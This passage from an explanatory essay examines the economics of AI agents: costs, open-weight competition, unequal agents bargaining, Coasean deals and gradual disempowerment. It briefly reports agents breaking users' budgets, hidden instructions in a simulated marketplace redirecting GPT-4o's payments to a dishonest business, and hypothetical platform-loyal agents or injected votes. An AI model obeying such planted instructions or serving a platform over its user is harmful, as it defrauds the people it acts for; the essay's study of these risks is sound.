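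These figures suggest that a well-funded professional uses agents on a far larger scale than a $20 subscriber. They don't show that the work was worth $2,400 a day, because the researchers don't pay for it themselves and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

### Have users gained more than providers?

Most users pay nothing. PPC Land reports that in March OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. If every subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect about $12 billion a year in subscriptions. The benefit to users could be much larger, because revenue excludes what free users gain and anything subscribers would have paid above $20. Economists can estimate this benefit by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. The benefit could also be smaller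 than people think, since the experienced developers in METR's trial took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

Free chatbots are also poor evidence that free agents will last. If each of the roughly 850 million people who use ChatGPT without subscribing delegated one task a week at EY's average cost, the total would be about $1 billion a week. At its August rate, ChatGPT's advertising would take a year to earn that much. EY's average may be too high for household errands, and running costs may fall. If neither is the case, subscribers, investors or sellers will have to pay for free agents.

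If investors cover a provider's losses, users temporarily get more than the whole gain from delegation. Suppose a provider charges $1 for a task that costs $1.20 to run and is worth $7 to the user. The user gains $6, although delegation creates only $5.80, and investors cover the other 20 cents. A provider can afford this while it is trying to win customers. How well users do afterwards depends on whether they have alternatives to that provider.

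### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model can limit what providers charge even if few private users run it themselves. Any company with enough computers can offer the model, so these companies compete mainly on price. A provider with a better model can charge extra only for the improvement.

That improvement is currently about three months' progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model on an index of AI capabilities. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months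 since January.

The gap between open-weight and closed models used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, averaged scores from four benchmarks and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

The value of a three-month lead depends on the task and the user. Suppose the best agent fails on 10% of 60-minute tasks and the open-weight one fails on 13%. By the earlier formula, if the user spends the optimal time checking each agent's work, the better agent saves about three minutes more per task. That is worth $1 to someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, and $10 to someone whose time is worth $200 an hour. If only the newest model can do the task, the open-weight model doesn't limit what the provider can charge. Interconnects, a newsletter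 about AI models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while open-weight models bring large savings once they can do a given task.

The fallback has other weaknesses. A model is only part of an agent, so the user would still need software, connected accounts and someone to maintain them. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. For buyers who won't use Chinese models, the lag is already six months. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, it hadn't yet released the weights, so no other company could undercut its price.

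### When unequal agents bargain

Some users can also gain more than others because they have better agents. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of inequality: whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect access to basic agents to be broad, but they expect inequality to continue in the most valuable uses because providers will charge more for better planning, reliability and tools. People with few alternatives may also depend more on their agents, so poor quality and service interruptions would hurt them most.

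Inequality matters even more when agents deal with one another, because one user's better agent can make another user worse off. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they got discounts of between 3.0% and 5.1% and paid about 2% more. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they received about 9.5% less.

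A private person selling a car through a weak agent could therefore lose more than someone buying one, though even 2% is a lot of money on an expensive purchase. Weak agents also broke their users' limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine main models, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with no more than 3% for the strongest models. The deals were simulated, the models are now old, and the comparison of payments uses only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed.

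For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in December 2025 which of their own belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Agents then traded for them without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and two assigned each person at random to Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the real market, which was one of the Opus-only versions, agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

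For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people with the weaker agent couldn't make up the difference that way.

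The losing side apparently didn't notice its disadvantage. Participants later rated the fairness of the deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 was balanced and either end was unfair to one side. The ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. An average near the middle can result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, and people may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. But participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so an ordinary user, who sees only her own deal, has even less to go on.

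Some of the advantage may end up with the provider. If a better agent saves its user $2.45 on each purchase and she makes ten a month, its provider could charge nearly $25 a month more for it. She would then gain little, while the people who bargain against her would still lose. In the experiment, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies, giving everyone a baseline service and certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. It presents neither as easy. A shop with a strong agent has little reason to limit itself to customers whose agents are equally strong. Sharp and colleagues discuss a public agent and subsidies for private ones, but warn that providing access through a single supplier could create lock-in. A free baseline would at least give everyone a better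 alternative to fall back on, even people who never used it.

### Who gains at work

An employee's share depends on her bargain with her firm, because the firm usually pays for the agents and owns what they produce. An analyst who is paid $400 a day might produce work worth $600. With agents that cost $100 a day, she might produce work worth $1,000, a gain of $300 after the cost of the agents. If few people can direct agents as well as she can, rival employers will bid for her and she can ask for much of that $300. Her firm doesn't need to raise her pay if anyone could do the same with those agents. The firm may not keep the $300 either, because competitors with the same agents may force it to cut its prices, and the provider may charge more for the agents.

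Spending on agents could exceed wages. Caro-Burnett cites Jensen Huang, who said in March that he would worry if an engineer on a $500,000 salary used less than $250,000 worth of tokens in a year. Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from such spending, but the median researcher at OpenAI already uses far more than that, at $2,400 a day or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A firm that spends this much on agents for each employee will want to know whether to credit the agents or the employee for the results.

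Sharp and colleagues think that agents able to run whole business processes could shift national income from workers to the owners of capital. The evidence so far is mixed and mostly predates such agents. They cite research that found little change in overall employment, but in the industries most exposed to AI, hiring of junior staff fell while senior employment stayed stable or grew. Other studies found that AI assistants made less experienced workers more productive. However, higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay, and the productivity gain may disappear if agents do the whole job.

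Caro-Burnett notes that large firms can also negotiate prices, permissions and limits on autonomy with providers, whereas individuals must accept the plans on offer or go without. An employee may therefore work with better and cheaper agents than she could rent herself, but the firm decides whether to share the savings with her.

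## Does mass delegation give people more power or less?

An agent gives its user an advantage over people without one. Once millions of people have agents, some of that advantage disappears, but those people may also be able to make deals and form groups that used to take too much effort. The argument that ordinary people would gain power overall rests on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase.

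### A bargain between neighbours

Suppose a man practises the drums every evening, which is worth $60 a month to him. Quiet evenings are worth $100 a month to the nurse next door. If he has the right to play, she can pay him $80 a month to stop, and each of them is $20 better off. If she has the right to quiet, he would have to pay her at least $100 a month to play, which is more than playing is worth to him. The evenings end up quiet in both cases, and the law affects only whether she pays him.

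This works only if bargaining costs less than the deal is worth. Each neighbour has to find out what the other would accept, agree on terms and check that the other keeps to them. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. If the time and awkwardness cost the two neighbours a total of $50 a month, that exceeds the $40 the deal would create, so he keeps drumming. If their agents could settle the matter for a dollar, she would get her quiet evenings.

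### The hopeful case

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce such costs throughout the economy. A family might buy a home once a decade from people who sell them every week, but its agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions. Some phone companies profit when customers choose contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. An agent could work out which contract is cheapest for its user.

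Agents can also bargain for longer than people, because they don't get tired or run out of free time. An agent could start negotiating for a summer rental eighteen months ahead and talk to many owners at once. Agents could help, too, when a job applicant is afraid to ask about maternity leave in case the question counts against her. If applicants and employers agreed that agents would ask every employer every permitted question, asking would reveal nothing about her.

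Few people will spend an hour complaining to get a $15 refund, and companies can rely on that. If an agent can pursue the refund for a few cents, small claims become worth making.

The boldest claims are about agents helping people organise. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a company that wants to increase its factory's emissions and 10,000 residents whose agents immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. Suppose each resident would pay $5 a month to avoid the smell, and a filter would cost $20,000 a month. Together the residents would pay up to $50,000 a month, more than enough for the filter, but nobody will spend weeks organising to save $5 a month. Companies have lawyers and lobbyists for this kind of work, and agents could give residents something similar.

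Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He would like negotiated prices to replace many blunt rules. A delivery van could pay the residents of a street where a child has asthma, or take another route if that were cheaper. A woman in labour could pass for free. Courts would still enforce contracts, and governments would still ban things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) similarly envisions agents as "our faithful representatives".

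But even when bargaining is easy, people are still tempted to let others pay. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must raise $20,000 for the filter. Each resident's agent could promise $2.50 a month if 8,000 people join. A resident who expects 8,000 others to join can still refuse and enjoy the clean air for free.

If everyone must consent, one person can hold out for more money. Krier discusses a developer who needs every homeowner in a neighbourhood to agree. In his solution, the owners privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these prices into one offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that overstating that price would risk the deal without raising the owner's payment.

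Paying every owner the same price doesn't always stop them from exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000. The lowest price all three would accept is $40,000, so the developer pays $120,000 in total. If the third owner claims to want $50,000, all three receive $50,000, provided the site is worth more than $150,000 to the developer. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration better.

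It also matters who starts with which rights. The drummer receives $80 a month under one rule and nothing under the other. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash at once. He would let existing law and democratic politics decide these starting rights. His case therefore depends on people keeping enough political power to defend their rights, and critics of mass delegation doubt that they will keep it.

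### The contrary case

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't function without them. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and judgement, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. Losing influence in one area can cause losses in another, because money affects politics and culture, which in turn affect who gets the money. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

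Mass delegation can leave workers with less power even if no one wants that outcome. Suppose 1,000 clerks work for a city, and each would gain $10 a day by delegating most of her work to an agent. Each clerk who delegates makes a strike slightly less disruptive, which costs every other clerk two cents a day in bargaining power, or about $20 a day in total. If they all delegate, each gains $10 a day but loses about $20, even though each made a sensible choice.

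This is an externality like the drummer's noise, so Krier would have the clerks' agents negotiate a limit. That could work if the clerks acted early and the city couldn't replace them, but not if the city could buy the same agents and hire nobody.

Sharma and colleagues connect the loss of personal judgement to this process. Competition will favour people who let AI distort their values or decisions if they still get more done than people who don't. Important work could then drift away from what people would want on reflection, even with a person nominally in charge of each piece.

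A related argument is that AI could weaken governments' financial incentive to educate their citizens. Suppose a government spends $50,000 on a person's schooling and collects an extra $80,000 in tax over her lifetime as a result. The government gains even if it cares nothing for her welfare. If AI does most of the work she would have done, and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the government loses money on her schooling. Writers who make this argument call the loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which governments that rely on oil revenue neglect their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that governments tax the tokens that AI models process, and that they start before they lose their incentive to act.

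The hopeful and contrary cases both assume that agents will be able to do a great deal. They differ on whether people's gains from bargaining cancel out, who controls the agents, and whether people keep political leverage.

### Do the gains cancel out?

Quiet evenings create value because they are worth more to the nurse than drumming is to her neighbour. Other successes only transfer money. For example, a shop might refund $300 when a television's price falls. This policy costs the shop an average of $15 per television if one buyer in twenty asks for the refund, but $300 if every buyer's agent asks. The shop would then probably end the policy or raise its prices. Inattentive buyers would no longer subsidise attentive ones, which is fairer, but buyers wouldn't each gain $300.

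Agents can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 100 jobs, and each sends ten applications. If only one applicant has an agent that sends 100, that person gains a large advantage. If everyone has one, each employer receives 1,000 applications instead of 100, with no more jobs to fill. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which AI help with writing a CV improved people's chances of being hired, as well as reports of employers overwhelmed by AI-written applications. Both can be true, because a tool that helps one applicant can slow down the whole market when many people use it.

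Some of the old effort was also informative. A commenter on Krier's essay points out that a tailored application used to show that the applicant really wanted the job. Employers could restore that signal by charging a small application fee, much as the internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge automated visitors. But a dollar per application is a bigger burden for someone out of work than for someone looking for a better salary.

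Sellers will adapt too. Price differences largely survived the internet, although economists once expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that companies may respond to agents by making prices more confusing, or use what agents reveal about their users to charge each person as much as possible. They conclude that the overall effect on welfare is still an open question.

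### Markets full of agents

Researchers have begun to test such markets in simulation. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. An order that meets all her requirements is worth twice the average price of the food, and any other order is worth nothing. If the average price is $20, an $18 order leaves her $22 better off if it meets her requirements and $18 worse off if it doesn't.

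When the marketplace gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, the leading models still did better than a rule of buying the cheapest meal with the right dishes. The rule ignored details such as parking, which the agents could ask about. This supports the hopeful case, because asking several restaurants about parking is the kind of effort people skip.

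Customers did worse when their agents had more restaurants to choose from. In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers compared searches that returned three results with searches that returned 100. With 100 results, the customers' total gain was 4.3% lower for GPT-4o, 44% lower for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% lower for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better as a result.

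Agents were also too quick to accept an offer. Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In most cases, answering first gave a business 10 to 30 times the chance of a sale. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good, but if agents habitually buy this way, businesses have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good food or low prices.

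The marketplace could probably reduce this bias by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. People also often accept the first decent offer. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues' work, Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace, not with an ideal shopper. By that standard, a hurried agent may still be an improvement for someone who would have phoned only one restaurant.

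The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market was also static. Businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales, so the simulation can't show how far they would go to exploit the agents' habits. The agents were trying to serve their customers, so all the losses came from mistakes rather than disloyalty.

### Who controls the agents?

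Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers for use on that platform. A borrowed agent may work better there, but like other platform agents, it may put the platform's interests first.

Rothschild expects users to have their own agents, which will communicate directly with businesses' agents. He thinks this could weaken the large platforms, because businesses could reach customers more easily without them. But the platforms can prevent this by not letting their agents communicate with outsiders. If they do, he expects them to keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

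Krier argues that competition will keep agents loyal because users will quickly abandon a "parasitic" agent if switching costs approach zero. But switching costs are still high, and users may not notice disloyalty, so competition could keep agents loyal only if switching becomes much easier and somebody tests the agents for disloyalty.

He also suggests that good agents will become cheap enough for everyone, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He proposes public vouchers for people who can't afford an agent. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site, which published his essay, objects that a world of contracts for everything might still favour people with better agents. The comparison with phones is weak if agents perform better with more computing power, because rich users can then buy an advantage in every important negotiation.

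Providers may have better agents than even the richest user can buy, because a company can use its own model internally without selling it. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public models, so it would be even further behind a stronger model that a provider kept to itself.

An AI provider that keeps its strongest model for itself could use it to set prices, draft contracts or lobby governments, while its customers negotiated with a weaker one. But the provider might have a good reason to hold the model back. If the model were hard to control, releasing it would reduce the inequality but could endanger everyone.

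### Millions of users, a few models

Three companies supply most agents, so a single fault can affect a large part of the population at once. Suppose a million people have agents that each pay a bill to the wrong account on one day in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, about 1,000 people need help on any given day, and their banks can cope. If the agents share a model and all fail on the same day, a million payments go to the wrong account about once every three years. The average number of errors is the same, but a million in one day could overwhelm the banks.

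Using models from several companies would help only if the models had different weaknesses. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the preference for first offers appeared in every model, so a business could have exploited it whichever provider its customers used. Resistance to manipulation varied more between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions, while some hidden instructions redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business.

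Shared models would be most dangerous in politics. Krier imagines agents that know their users' values and take part in democratic decisions on their behalf. Suppose 50 million people vote on a proposal, and 30 million of them leave the choice to agents. If a fault or a hidden instruction turns 2% of the delegated votes from yes to no, 600,000 votes switch sides and the margin shifts by 1.2 million. That could decide a close contest, and no voter could detect the problem by checking what her own agent did.

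### Do people keep political leverage?

Some critics think Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate the danger. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control, and expects ownership of AI to be spread widely because companies can copy good models cheaply. It says that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite in this way. It also sees no reason to expect AI systems in rival countries to collude against people.

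This is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will conspire, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. A thousand employers can each decide independently to stop hiring. Widespread ownership of AI agents would protect people better, because they would receive income from the agents that replaced them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappear, income will still go to the people who own capital, and governments can tax it. These owners will also continue to influence culture through what they buy. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have every reason to stop a process that was about to disempower them, and a truthful AI would warn them. The essay therefore concludes that unless AI pursues its own goals, power is much more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by all humans.

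This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is much less reassuring for the clerk, who may own few shares and has no seat in the government. Her position depends on whether the owners share their income with her, and whether she can do anything if they don't.

Oil states show that governments don't always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Oman is one example, although *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* names it as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, yet its infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

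Political institutions can therefore protect people whose work the state doesn't need for revenue. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. But oil states still need people to run ministries and serve in the army, and those people can refuse orders. If agents did most of that work too, a government that ignored an election would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

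Bargaining can't solve this problem, because nobody can force a government to honour a deal with its own citizens. Krier acknowledges this and proposes that agents audit public spending, look for corruption and make abuses harder to hide. That would help voters who can still remove a government, but it would do much less for people who can see what their rulers are doing and can't stop them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because disempowerment would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond with the help of better AI. This is reasonable for problems that stay equally easy to fix, but a loss of leverage may get harder to fix over time. The city's clerks could stop nine-tenths of the work by striking when agents do a tenth of it, but only a tenth if they waited until agents did the rest.
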